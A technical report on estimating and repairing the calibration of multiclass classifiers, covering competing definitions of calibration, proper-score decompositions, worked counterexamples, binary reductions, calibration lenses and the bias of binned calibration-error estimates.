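# Estimating the calibration of multiclass classifiers from limited data

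## Calibration and the calibration function

A probabilistic classifier takes an input, such as a microscope image of a tissue sample, and returns a probability for each of several classes, such as four grades of tumour. It is calibrated if those probabilities match how often the classes actually occur. Of the images for which it returns (0.5, 0.1, 0.1, 0.3), half should show a grade 1 tumour, a tenth grade 2, a tenth grade 3 and three tenths grade 4.

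The idea of calibration comes from weather forecasting. *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reprints a table from 1920 that sorts 123 rain forecasts by their stated probability. Fifteen of them lay between 40 and 49 per cent, and rain followed eight of those, or 53 per cent, so the forecasts in that range were slightly too low. Machine learning researchers adopted the idea because many classifiers, from boosted trees to neural networks, give poor probabilities even when they mostly pick the right class. This matters when decisions depend on the probabilities. If a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss, acting when the probability exceeds 0.8 minimises expected loss, but only if events given a probability of 0.8 happen 80 per cent of the time.

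K is the number of classes, f the classifier, X a random input and Y its label. The label is a one-hot vector, with a 1 in the position of the true class and 0 in the other K−1 positions, so the average of many labels is the vector of class frequencies. The prediction f(X) is also a vector of K numbers, which are nonnegative and sum to one. The set of all such vectors is the probability simplex. Since the last entry follows from the others, the simplex has K−1 dimensions. For K = 2 it is an interval, and for K = 3 it is a triangle whose corners are the three predictions of complete certainty. For the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet image collection, it has 999 dimensions.

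Everything about the calibration of f sits in one function on the simplex, which Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating model calibration in classification*, call the calibration function:

r(p) = P(Y | f(X) = p)

In words, r takes a prediction p and returns the true class frequencies among the inputs that receive exactly that prediction.

### Three definitions of calibrated

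Researchers use the word "calibrated" for at least three conditions, where fₖ(X) is the probability that f gives to class k:

- Full calibration: r(p) = p for every vector p that f produces.
- Classwise calibration: P(class k | fₖ(X) = s) = s, for every class k and every value s.
- Top-class calibration: P(the predicted class is right | its probability is s) = s, for every s, where the predicted class is the one with the largest probability.

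Full calibration is also called canonical, strong, joint or distribution calibration, and top-class calibration is called confidence or top-label calibration.

Full calibration implies the other two. Predictions that give class k the probability s may differ in their other entries, but under full calibration class k occurs with frequency s for each of them, and therefore for the whole group. The same averaging argument applies to the largest entry. The converse does not hold when there are three or more classes.

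With two classes, the three definitions are nearly equivalent. A prediction is then (s, 1−s), so the probability of one class determines the whole vector, and classwise and full calibration are the same condition. Top-class calibration, as defined by the formula above, is slightly weaker, although Vaicenavicius and colleagues and Silva Filho and colleagues count it as equivalent too. Suppose f returns (0.8, 0.2) half the time, and class 1 then occurs with frequency 0.9. The other half of the time it returns (0.2, 0.8), and class 2 occurs with frequency 0.7. The largest probability is always 0.8 and the predicted class is right 80 per cent of the time, so f is top-class calibrated even though both of its predictions are off by 0.1. The two errors cancel because the definition ignores which class was predicted. *Calibration tests in multi-class classification* (Widmann, Lindsten and Zachariah,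 2019) makes this point in a footnote. If the condition has to hold separately for each predicted class, all three definitions coincide for K = 2.

Whether the weaker conditions are enough depends on the use. Widmann and colleagues compare the tumour predictions (0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.1, 0.1, 0.3). A top-class check puts them in the same group, but the predicted probability of a grade 3 or 4 tumour is 0.2 in the first and 0.4 in the second. A doctor weighing an aggressive therapy needs this probability.

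### Why r needs estimating

The calibration function r cannot be observed directly, because each labelled example has only one label, which is a corner of the simplex rather than a frequency. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) gives the simplest case, in which a predicted probability of 0.7 is off by 0.3 if the class occurs and by 0.7 if it does not. Neither error is evidence about calibration on its own, but ten examples with that same prediction, seven of them in the class, would provide some evidence.

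Most classifiers return continuous values, so two inputs almost never get exactly the same vector. The ten examples with the same prediction therefore do not exist in practice, and at most one label is available for estimating r at any given p, so any estimate has to use labels from examples with other predictions. One approach is to pool examples with similar predictions, assuming that r changes little between them. Another is to assume that r follows a formula with a few unknown parameters.

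For K = 2, estimating the calibration function is ordinary regression of a 0/1 outcome on a number between 0 and 1, and a few hundred examples cover that interval fairly well. For larger K, the outcome is a vector and the predictor is a point in K−1 dimensions, so it is much harder to find predictions that are close together. If every probability is rounded to a multiple of 0.1, there are 11 possible predictions for two classes, 66 for three and 92,378 for ten. Held-out calibration sets usually contain between a few hundred and a few tens of thousands of labelled examples. Real predictions are not spread evenly over the simplex, which makes estimation easier, but Popordanoska, Sayer and Blaschko (2022), in *A Consistent and Differentiable Lp Canonical Calibration Error Estimator*, still name this curse of dimensionality as the main obstacle to estimating full calibration.

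### Calibration error

Calibration error sums up the gap between r and the identity in one number. It is the average distance between a prediction and the true frequencies behind it,

CE = E[ d( f(X), r(f(X)) ) ],

where E is the average over the population and d is a distance on the simplex. Three choices of d recur. The L1 distance adds up the absolute differences over the K classes; half of it is the amount of probability that would have to move between classes to turn p into r(p). The L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance. The squared distance is the square of that, and it weights large gaps more heavily.

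Silva Filho and colleagues illustrate these with a small three-class example. Ten inputs form the whole population, and f gives only two different predictions, so r is known exactly.

| Prediction p | Inputs | True frequencies r(p) | L1 | L2 | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1, 0) | 4 | (0.75, 0.25, 0) | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.045 |
| (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | 6 | (0.17, 0.50, 0.33) | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.296 |
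| Average over the ten | | | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.195 |

Papers use different conventions, so their published numbers are not always comparable. Popordanoska and colleagues define the L2 error as the square root of the average squared distance, which gives 0.44 here instead of 0.41. With two classes, many papers count the gap for only one class, which halves the L1 error. "Expected calibration error" (ECE) sometimes means the true L1 error, but more often means an estimate of it made by grouping predictions into bins.

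There is a second way to write calibration error, which avoids r altogether. Take the residual Y − f(X), the label minus the prediction. If f is fully calibrated, the residual averages to zero at every prediction, so no function of the prediction can correlate with it. A test function w looks for such a correlation: it takes a prediction and returns K weights. For a chosen class W of test functions, the calibration error is the largest average product that any of them achieves:

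CE(W) = sup over w in W of E[ w(f(X)) · (Y − f(X)) ]

The dot means multiplying entry by entry and adding up. Since w is constant among inputs with the same prediction, replacing Y by its average r(f(X)) doesn't change the value. This replacement connects the formula to the earlier one. It also makes the formula attractive, because we can observe every quantity in it except the best w.

The number's meaning depends on W. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) uses Hölder's inequality to recover the distances above. If W contains every function whose weights lie between −1 and 1, the best weights at each prediction are the signs of r(p) − p, and the product is the sum of absolute gaps, which is the L1 error. In the table, the best weights for the second prediction are (−1, 1, 1), which give 0.43 + 0.30 + 0.13, or 0.87 if the gaps are not rounded first. If W contains every function whose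 weight vector has length at most 1, the best weight vector points from p to r(p), and the result is the L2 error. Limiting the average squared length of w, instead of its length at each point, gives the square root of the squared error.

W must be limited in some way. Widmann and colleagues show that if W contains all continuous functions, the error is either zero or infinite, because doubling a test function that gives a positive value doubles that value. Limiting only the size of the test functions is not enough when the data are finite. Suppose f is perfectly calibrated and all its predictions lie very near (0.7, 0.3) but no two are equal. A test function that may take any value between −1 and 1 at each point can then match the sign of every residual, which makes the average product about 0.84 when the true error is zero. Smaller classes of test functions, such as those that cannot change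 quickly between neighbouring predictions, are less prone to this overfitting, but they measure something weaker than the L1 error. Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum (2024), in *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration*, treat the choice of W as the central design decision for this reason.

### Proper scores and the constant predictor

Calibration is only part of what makes a prediction good. A proper score is a loss whose expected value is lowest when the prediction equals the true probabilities. The two most common are the Brier score, the squared distance between the prediction and the label, and log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true class.

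Every proper score splits into two parts. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, proved this for any finite number of classes; DeGroot and Fienberg had already done it for two. The argument is short. Fix a prediction p and write q = r(p). The labels behind p follow the frequencies q, so for the Brier score the expected loss at p is

‖p − q‖² + Σ qₖ(1 − qₖ).

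The first term is the squared gap between prediction and truth. The second does not depend on p and is the loss that remains even if one predicts q. Averaged over all predictions, the first term becomes the squared calibration error and the second the refinement error. For log loss, the same steps give the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from p and the Shannon entropy of q. In the ten-input example, the Brier score is 0.712, of which 0.195 is squared calibration error and 0.517 is refinement error.

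Refinement error is low when the inputs that share a prediction mostly share a class, so it measures how well f tells the classes apart. A classifier can be perfectly calibrated and fail at this completely. The standard example is the constant predictor, which always returns the overall class frequencies. Every input receives the same prediction p, so the class frequencies among inputs with that prediction are the overall ones, and r(p) = p. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) gives an example with two equally common kinds of input, one positive 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent. A classifier that always returns 1/2 has no calibration error. Its Brier score, counted for the positive class only, is 0.25, while a classifier that returns 0.9 for the first kind and 0.1 for the second scores 0.09. The difference of 0.16 comes from information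 in the input that the constant predictor does not use, and no calibration check will detect this loss.

Vaicenavicius and colleagues prove that the classifier that returns P(Y | h(X)) is fully calibrated for any function h of the input X. A constant h gives the constant predictor, and an h that keeps all the information in X gives the ideal classifier, P(Y | X). There are usually infinitely many calibrated classifiers between these two.

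### Measuring the error and repairing it

"Calibration" can refer to two tasks. The first is to estimate the calibration error of a classifier f from n labelled examples, or to decide whether that error is zero. The second is to correct the predictions of f by using the n examples to learn a recalibration map g, a function from the simplex to itself, and then returning g(f(X)) instead of f(X), which leaves f unchanged.

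*Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) shows that for any proper score, the best possible map is g = r, the score left after applying it is the refinement error of f, and the drop in score is the calibration error. Knowing r would therefore be enough both to measure miscalibration and to repair it. With limited data, r has to be estimated, and an estimate good enough for repair may not be good enough for measurement. A crude repair still helps as long as g(p) is closer to r(p) than p was, but a measurement has to get the size of the gap between p and r(p) right, and noise in the estimate can easily look like miscalibration.

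Calibration error alone is not enough to judge a repair, because the constant predictor is also a recalibration map. In the ten-input example, it returns (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) for every input, which removes all the calibration error and lowers the Brier score from 0.712 to 0.640. The best map also removes all the calibration error, but it lowers the Brier score to 0.517. The difference between the two scores is the refinement lost by the constant map. Gopalan and colleagues rule out the trivial solution by requiring that the repair not increase the squared loss.

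Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) go further in *CalArena*, a benchmark that ranks recalibration methods by the change in a proper score. They regard measuring multiclass calibration error as an open problem, but argue that recalibration methods can be compared without measuring it. A map g can't lower the refinement error of f, so if the score falls, the calibration error must have fallen by at least as much. Suppose, in the ten-input example, that g moves (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) to (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) and leaves the other prediction unchanged. The Brier score drops from 0.712 to 0.584, so the squared calibration error must have fallen by at least 0.128. An error of 0.067 remains, but this can't be determined from the score alone.

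## Two examples that pass class-by-class checks and are still miscalibrated

Classwise and top-class calibration are much easier to check than full calibration, but a classifier can pass both checks and still be miscalibrated. Vaicenavicius and colleagues constructed a three-class example in which every predicted probability vector is wrong. The classifier returns the six orderings of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, each for a sixth of the inputs. The last two columns give the predicted and true values of a bet that pays 1 if class 1 occurs, loses 1 if class 2 occurs, and is void if class 3 occurs.

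| Prediction p | True frequencies r(p) | Predicted value of the bet | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) | (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) | −0.2 | 0 |
| (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) | (0, 0.7, 0.3) | −0.5 | −0.7 |
| (0.3, 0.1, 0.6) | (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) | 0.2 | 0 |
| (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) | (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) | (0.7, 0, 0.3) | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Class 1 is given probability 0.1 in two rows, and its frequencies there are 0.2 and 0, which average to 0.1. Its frequencies are 0.2 and 0.4 where it is given 0.3, and 0.7 and 0.5 where it is given 0.6, so these also average to the predicted values. Class 2 has the same pairs of frequencies in different rows, and class 3's predictions are exactly right in every row, so all three classes pass. The largest probability is always 0.6, and the predicted class is right with frequency 0.6, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5,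 0.7 and 0.5 in the six rows. These average to 0.6, so the top-class check passes too.

Yet every row puts 0.1 of probability on the wrong one of the first two classes. The L1 distance is 0.2 for each prediction, so the L1 calibration error is also 0.2. The class-by-class checks don't detect this error because they pool predictions that err in opposite directions.

The error hurts anyone who compares class 1 with class 2. Consider a bet that wins 1 if the class is 1 and loses 1 if it is 2. After the prediction (0.3, 0.1, 0.6), someone who trusts f would pay up to 0.2 for this bet, which is worth 0 on average. An opponent who knows r can sell the bet when f overvalues it and buy it when f undervalues it, gaining almost 0.2 per bet on average. The opponent is using a test function with weights (1, −1, 0) or (−1, 1, 0), depending on the prediction. Someone who only bets on one class against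 the other two, and looks only at that class's probability, gets fair odds on average.

### Merging classes

Merging two classes gives a new check when there are four classes but not when there are three, because "class 1 or 2" is then the same event as "not class 3". Gopalan and colleagues describe the problem for an image classifier whose only animal classes are cat and dog. Its probabilities for cat and for dog may each be calibrated while their sum is far from the frequency of "cat or dog". The small example below has four equally common predictions.

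| Prediction p | True frequencies r(p) | "Class 1 or 2", predicted | "Class 1 or 2", true |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2) | (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| (0.3, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4) | (0.2, 0, 0.3, 0.5) | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| (0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.2) | (0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.3) | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| (0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.4) | (0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3) | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Each class is given only two different probabilities, each in two rows. When class 1 or class 2 is given 0.3, its actual frequency is 0.4 in one row and 0.2 in the other. When either is given 0.1, its frequencies are 0 and 0.2. For classes 3 and 4, the frequencies are 0.1 and 0.3 where the prediction is 0.2, and 0.5 and 0.3 where it is 0.4. Each pair of frequencies averages to the predicted probability, so all four classes pass the class-by-class check.

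Within a row, however, the predictions for classes 1 and 2 are wrong in the same direction, so adding their probabilities adds the errors. The merged probability is off by 0.2 in every row. It also ranks the inputs wrongly, since the event is more common where f predicts 0.2 than where it predicts 0.4. Suppose a user acts whenever "class 1 or 2" has a probability above 0.3. The user would act in the first and last rows if given the true frequencies, but acts in the first three when given the predictions, and so decides wrongly for three quarters of the inputs.

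Of the seven ways to divide the four classes into two groups, only 1 and 2 against 3 and 4 reveals this error. The other six, including 1 and 3 against 2 and 4 and 1 and 4 against 2 and 3, give correct probabilities in every row. Ten classes have 511 such divisions, and the number roughly doubles with each further class. Gopalan and colleagues look for guarantees that cover all these divisions at once.

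The top-class check does detect the miscalibration here. In the first row the largest probability is 0.3, but whichever of the two tied classes f picks, it is right with frequency 0.4. Silva Filho and colleagues give a similar three-class example, in which all classes pass but predictions with a largest probability of 0.4 are right only 35 per cent of the time. A classifier can also pass the top-class check and fail the class-by-class checks. Vaicenavicius and colleagues describe one that returns (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6, 0) equally often, with true frequencies (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.5, 0.2). It is right 60 per cent of the time, as predicted, but all three classes fail. Neither top-class nor class-by-class calibration therefore implies the other, although top-class calibration is commonly described as the weakest condition, including in *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification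 via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025).

### Reductions to binary problems

Practitioners still check and repair calibration in these weaker senses because full calibration needs far more data. Classwise calibration replaces one regression on K−1 dimensions with K separate regressions of a yes-or-no outcome on one number, which two-class methods already handle. In *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, Gupta and Ramdas (2021) consider full calibration infeasible to achieve or verify with as few as four or five classes, and they give a systematic way to reduce the weaker conditions to binary problems.

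They also propose a new condition, because they think top-class calibration measures the wrong thing. Suppose a doctor tells a patient that disease D is the most likely diagnosis, with probability 0.6. If the classifier is top-class calibrated, 60 per cent of all patients whose most likely diagnosis is given probability 0.6 have the disease they were told, whichever disease that was. But the patient wants to know how many of those who were also told D have it. In their example, half the patients are told "disease 1, 0.6", and 20 per cent of them have it. The other half are told "disease 2, 0.6", and all of them have it. The top-class error is zero, but the probability given to each group is off by 0.4.

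Top-label calibration therefore conditions on the predicted class as well. If c(X) is the predicted class and s(X) its probability, it requires

P(Y = c(X) | c(X), s(X)) = s(X).

Some papers use "top-label calibration" to mean what this report calls top-class calibration, but here it refers to the stricter condition. Kartik Gupta and others had already extended top-class calibration to the second-largest probability, the third-largest and so on, and Gupta and Ramdas do the same for top-label calibration. The three-class classifier above passes all of these checks. For instance, whenever it gives class 1 a probability of 0.3, class 1 is its second choice, so conditioning on rank as well groups together the same predictions as the classwise check.

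The reductions differ in how they use the data. The table assumes 1,000 equally common classes, n = 25,000, and a classifier that is right 80 per cent of the time and predicts all classes equally often.

| Condition | Binary question | Problems | Examples in each | Positives in each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-class | Is the predicted class right? | 1 | 25,000 | 20,000 |
| Top-label | Is the predicted class right, given that it is class k? | 1,000 | 25 | 20 |
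| Classwise | Is the true class k? | 1,000 | 25,000 | 25 |

For each binary problem, Gupta and Ramdas use histogram binning, which sorts the examples by predicted probability, divides them into bins of roughly equal size, and replaces every prediction in a bin with the frequency observed there. If each bin holds at least m examples, the expected error is at most √(1/(2m)), plus a term that can be made arbitrarily small. This bound holds for the top-label error and for the classwise error averaged over classes. The proof assumes only that the examples are independent draws from one distribution. With m = 50 the bound is 0.1, and Gupta and Ramdas recommend 50 to 150 examples per bin.

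With 1,000 classes, this guarantee is of little use. The top-label version needs at least m predictions of every class, and 25,000 examples can provide 50 predictions each for at most 500 classes. The classwise version has enough examples, but almost all of them are negatives. Bins of 50 give 500 bins per class, and 25 positives can fall in at most 25 of them, so at least 475 bins return a probability of exactly zero. The bound of 0.1 still holds, but a predictor that always returns zero also meets it for a class with frequency 0.001.

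The experiments show the same dependence on the number of examples per class. Gupta and Ramdas recalibrated four neural networks on two image collections, CIFAR-10 with 10 classes and CIFAR-100 with 100, using 5,000 examples for calibration, 10,000 for testing and 15 bins per problem. On CIFAR-10, top-label binning lowered the top-label error of a ResNet-50 network from 0.025 to 0.020, and the largest error in any class and bin from 0.315 to 0.107. On CIFAR-100, it raised the average error for all four networks, for example from 0.118 to 0.143 for ResNet-50. With 100 classes, the calibration set had an average of 50 predictions per class, or about three per bin, and one class was predicted only 31 times. They expect binning to be competitive with at least 200 calibration examples per class, which would mean 200,000 for 1,000 classes.

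Classwise binning had the lowest classwise error on both collections, since each of its problems uses all 5,000 examples. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, it lowered the average error per class from 0.0022 to 0.0016. These averages are small because most classes have a probability near zero for most images. An average of 0.0022 adds up to 0.22 over 100 classes, though some of that may be noise in the estimate.

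When each class is corrected separately, the K corrected probabilities also need not sum to one. Dividing by their sum fixes this but loses the guarantee. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the classwise error was 0.0046 before recalibration, 0.0028 after classwise binning, and 0.0050 after the binned probabilities were normalised. Berta and colleagues also warn in *CalArena* that one-versus-rest recalibration may distort the relative probabilities of the classes, and the bet on class 1 against class 2 depends on these.

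It is harder to say how much top-class checks miss in practice. Gupta and Ramdas find that the top-label error on CIFAR-10 is often two to three times the top-class error. In one of their plots for ResNet-50, predictions between 0.5 and 0.6 are right about as often as stated overall, but only about 20 per cent of the time when the model predicts class 1 and about 90 per cent when it predicts class 8. Some of this is probably noise, because around 92 per cent of the test predictions lie above 0.9, which leaves some 800 for the lower bins, or about ten for each class and bin. With ten examples, a frequency near one half has a standard error of 0.16. The result for predictions above 0.9 is more convincing because class 4 accounts for roughly 800 test images there. These predictions are off by about 0.01 overall but by about 0.05 for class 4.

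Setting a minimum number of examples per bin gives rare classes fewer bins. Gupta and Ramdas recalibrated a random forest, an average of many decision trees, on a forest-cover dataset with seven classes and n = 40,671. The classifier predicted the rarest class for only 183 calibration examples. With at least 100 examples per bin, this class got a single bin, and the errors after recalibration were fairly even across classes. Giving every class 50 bins made calibration worse for the rare classes. In theory, the expected error with bins of 100 is at most 0.07, and the largest error over all classes and bins is at most 0.21 with 90 per cent probability.

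In *Multi-Class Uncertainty Calibration via Mutual Information Maximization-based Binning*, Patel, Beluch and colleagues (2020) deal with the shortage of positives by merging the binary problems of similar classes and fitting one correction to all of them. A calibration set of 1,000 ImageNet images has about one positive per class, but the merged problem has 1,000. The shared correction is biased if the classes are miscalibrated in different ways, but Patel and colleagues expect the variance of separate corrections to be the larger problem when the calibration set is small.

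### Calibration lenses

Vaicenavicius and colleagues offer a more general way to choose what to check when there are too few data to estimate r. They define a calibration lens as a function ψ that maps the true class and the prediction to a simpler outcome Z = ψ(Y, f(X)). The prediction p implies a probability for each value of Z, computed as if Y were drawn from p, and these probabilities are checked against the frequencies of Z. A fully calibrated f passes under every lens, so a failure under any lens proves miscalibration, but f can pass under one lens and still be miscalibrated in ways that lens doesn't show.

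One kind of lens merges the classes into fixed groups. Z is then the group containing the true class, and each group's implied probability is the sum of its classes' probabilities. Merging classes 1 and 2, and classes 3 and 4, shows that the four-class example is miscalibrated. Another kind of lens keeps the k largest probabilities. Z is then the true class's rank in the prediction if that rank is at most k, and "other" otherwise. With k = 1 this is the top-class check, and with larger k it has k dimensions regardless of the number of classes. The three-class example also passes with k = 2, because the two largest probabilities in all six predictions are 0.6 and 0.3, and the first and second choices are right with those frequencies.

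Merging classes can greatly reduce the data needed. With probabilities rounded to multiples of 0.1, going from ten classes to three groups reduces the number of possible predictions from 92,378 to 66. Vaicenavicius and colleagues did this for LeNet, a small neural network, on CIFAR-10, grouping classes 0 to 2, 3 to 5 and 6 to 9. With three groups, they could plot predictions on a triangle, drawing an arrow from the average prediction in each bin to the observed frequencies. The arrows were short, particularly where predictions were common, which is consistent with calibration. The plots for two larger networks, ResNet and DenseNet, were less consistent with it. The groups follow the numbering of the classes, so the result provides little evidence about calibration for groups that matter to someone using the classifier.

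It's better to choose the groups based on the decision the classifier will inform. If a doctor treats grade 3 and grade 4 tumours alike, the useful lens merges those two grades. It's also better to choose the lens before looking at the labels, because testing all 511 two-group divisions of ten classes at the 5 per cent level would produce about 26 failures on average, even for a perfectly calibrated classifier.

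A language model can phrase the same answer in countless ways, so equivalent answers must be merged before calibration can be checked. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) maps each generated text to one of a finite set of meanings, estimates the probability of each meaning from repeated samples, and applies a top-class check to the most likely one. Its plots show that base models, which have had only their initial training on text, are calibrated in this sense across various datasets and prompts.

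### When only the predicted label matters

Some uses need only the largest probability. Suppose a system accepts its own answer when that probability is high enough and otherwise passes the input to a person. If all mistakes are equally serious, the operator only needs to know how many accepted answers are wrong. With top-class calibration, 10,000 accepted answers with an average probability of 0.97 will contain about 300 mistakes, however the remaining 0.03 is divided among the other classes. The three-class classifier above is therefore adequate for this use. If mistakes are more serious for some predicted classes than for others, the operator needs top-label calibration.

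*Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) makes this case for the tasks of rejecting uncertain answers, detecting unfamiliar inputs and choosing which examples to label next, and calls stronger conditions "both difficult and useless" for them. It replaces the 1,000 classwise problems with the single problem of estimating whether the prediction is right. With 25,000 ImageNet calibration examples, each classwise problem has about 25 positives, while the single problem has roughly 20,000 positives and 5,000 negatives. For a group of ResNet networks, the top-class ECE was 15.3 per cent before recalibration, 7.5 per cent after histogram binning class by class, and 0.55 per cent after binning only the largest probability. The comparison favours the last method because top-class ECE measures exactly what it corrects. According to the paper, the method should not improve classwise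 calibration.

A forecaster rewarded for low top-class error can sometimes lower it by misreporting, because the forecaster also chooses which class gets the highest probability. Suppose the true probabilities are (0.5, 0.5, 0) and the error is measured on a single example. Reporting the truth gives a squared error of 0.25 whichever of the two classes occurs. Reporting (0.33, 0.33, 0.34) predicts the impossible class, which is certain to be wrong, but the squared error is only 0.34², or about 0.12. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) removes this incentive by adding the share of wrong predictions, divided by the number of examples n, to the squared top-class error. In this example, the honest report then scores 0.75 on average and the dishonest one 1.12. The added term is at most 1/n, so it hardly changes the measured error when there are thousands of examples.

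## Dividing the simplex into bins

The most direct way to estimate the whole of r is to pool predictions that lie close together. Divide the probability simplex into B regions, called bins, and treat r as constant within each. Then, for each bin that contains any examples:

1. Count the examples whose predictions fall in the bin, and call this number m.
2. Average their predictions, which gives p̄.
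3. Average their one-hot labels, which gives r̂, the class frequencies observed in the bin.
4. Compute the distance d(p̄, r̂).

The function that returns r̂ for every prediction in the bin is the histogram estimator of r. The ECE is the average of the distances, weighted by each bin's share of the examples:

ECE = Σ (m/n) · d(p̄, r̂), summed over the bins.

Suppose the 20 predictions in one bin average (0.58, 0.31, 0.11), and the three classes occur 9, 8 and 3 times. The observed frequencies r̂ are (0.45, 0.40, 0.15), and their L1 distance from the average prediction is 0.26. If n = 1,000, this bin has weight 0.02 and adds 0.0052 to the ECE. One could also recalibrate the classifier by replacing each prediction in the bin with r̂. Berta and colleagues therefore interpret the ECE as the result of fitting a recalibration map.

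With two classes, a reliability diagram plots the observed frequency in each bin against the average prediction, and the points of a calibrated classifier lie near the diagonal. The three-class version is the triangle on which Vaicenavicius and colleagues drew an arrow from p̄ to r̂ in each bin. For four classes, the diagram is drawn in a tetrahedron. With five or more, the simplex can't be drawn this way, so one has to merge classes first.

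### The number of bins

One simple way to form bins is to round every probability to a multiple of 0.1. Each bin then corresponds to one way of dividing ten tenths among K classes, so there are C(K+9, 10) bins, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

| Classes K | Grid points | Examples per point if n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 909 |
| 3 | 66 | 152 |
| 5 | 1,001 | 10 |
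| 10 | 92,378 | 0.1 |
| 100 | about 4 × 10¹³ | about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

At a fixed precision per coordinate, the number of bins grows polynomially in K, although papers often describe it as exponential. In *Sample-efficient Multiclass Calibration under ℓp Error*, Bairaktari and Nguyen (2025) round each probability down to a multiple of 1/λ and show that at most C(λ+K, K) different vectors can result. With λ = 10, this bound grows like K¹⁰ for large K, so doubling K multiplies it by about a thousand. At K = 10 the bound is 184,756, while a grid that ignores the requirement that probabilities sum to one has 11¹⁰ cells, or about 26 billion.

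These bins, however, become very coarse when K is large. With 100 classes, for example, a prediction that gives 0.05 to each of the first twenty and one that gives 0.05 to each of the next twenty both round down to a vector of zeros. They therefore share a bin, although their L1 distance is 2, the largest possible. To separate such predictions, λ has to grow with K, which makes the number of bins exponential in K. With λ = K, there are close to 4ᴷ bins, or about 10⁵⁹ for 100 classes. In *T-Cal*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2022) define tᴷ⁻¹ bins whose diameter is proportional to 1/t. With t = 10, that is 100 bins for three classes and a billion for ten.

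### Noise makes the estimate too high

Consider a perfectly calibrated classifier and a bin with one example, whose prediction is p. The observed frequency vector is then just the label. If class k occurs, its own probability is off by 1 − pₖ, and the other probabilities, which should all have been zero, add up to another 1 − pₖ. The L1 distance is 2(1 − pₖ). Since class k occurs with probability pₖ, the average distance is

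Σ pₖ · 2(1 − pₖ) = 2(1 − Σ pₖ²).

For p = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) this is 1.08, although the true error is zero.

More examples per bin reduce the noise. If m examples share the prediction p, the observed frequency of class k has variance pₖ(1 − pₖ)/m. The expected squared distance is the sum of these variances, (1 − Σ pₖ²)/m, which is 0.54/m for the same p. The L1 distance shrinks more slowly. By the normal approximation, class k contributes about 0.8 times the standard deviation of its observed frequency. For this p, the total is close to 1/√m, which is 0.20 with 25 examples, 0.10 with 100 and 0.02 with 2,500. In the bin of 20 examples above, a calibrated classifier would show a distance of about 0.23 on average, so the observed 0.26 is hardly evidence of miscalibration.

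For the squared error, a bin with m examples has weight m/n and noise of less than 1/m, so it adds less than 1/n to the bias, whatever m is. The total bias is therefore less than the number of occupied bins divided by n. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, prove a bound of B/n for two classes and B bins. They also show that this bound has the right order, since the bias is about B/(6n) for a calibrated classifier with evenly spread predictions. With n/20 bins, that bias stays at about 0.008 however large n is.

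The bias also depends on the classifier. In a bin with one example, a calibrated prediction of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) has an expected L1 distance of 0.08 from the one-hot label, compared with 1.08 for (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). Confident classifiers therefore tend to get a lower estimated ECE than less confident ones, even if both are calibrated. Vaicenavicius and colleagues give an extreme case with two equally common classes that the input separates perfectly. With one bin and one example, the ideal classifier has an estimated L1 error of 0, while a classifier that always predicts (0.5, 0.5), which is also calibrated, has an estimated error of 1.

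### Cancellation makes the estimate too low

Wide bins hold more examples, but errors within a bin can cancel. The three-class classifier from the previous section returns the six orderings of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Suppose the triangle is divided into four smaller triangles: one at each corner, where one class has a probability above 0.5, and one in the middle. Each corner bin then contains two of the six predictions. In the class 3 corner these are (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) and (0.3, 0.1, 0.6), and both have true frequencies (0.2, 0.2, 0.6). The average prediction is also (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), so the distance between the two averages is zero. The same happens in the other two corners. With unlimited data the ECE therefore converges to 0, although the true L1 error is 0.2.

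Vaicenavicius and colleagues prove that this bias can only lower the ECE. If the bins are fixed in advance and d is convex, the ECE converges to a value no greater than the true calibration error as n grows without limit. This follows from Jensen's inequality, by which the distance between two averages is at most the average of the distances. For the L1 distance, the limit equals the true calibration error as long as each class's error keeps the same sign throughout a bin. For the squared distance, equality requires the error to be constant within each bin.

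Cutting each corner triangle into four again gives 13 bins and puts the six predictions into separate bins, so the ECE now converges to the correct value of 0.2, but it needs more data to do so. The true squared error is 0.02, and with m examples for each prediction, its estimate averages 0.02 + 0.52/m. At m = 26, or 156 examples in all, noise makes the average estimate twice the true value.

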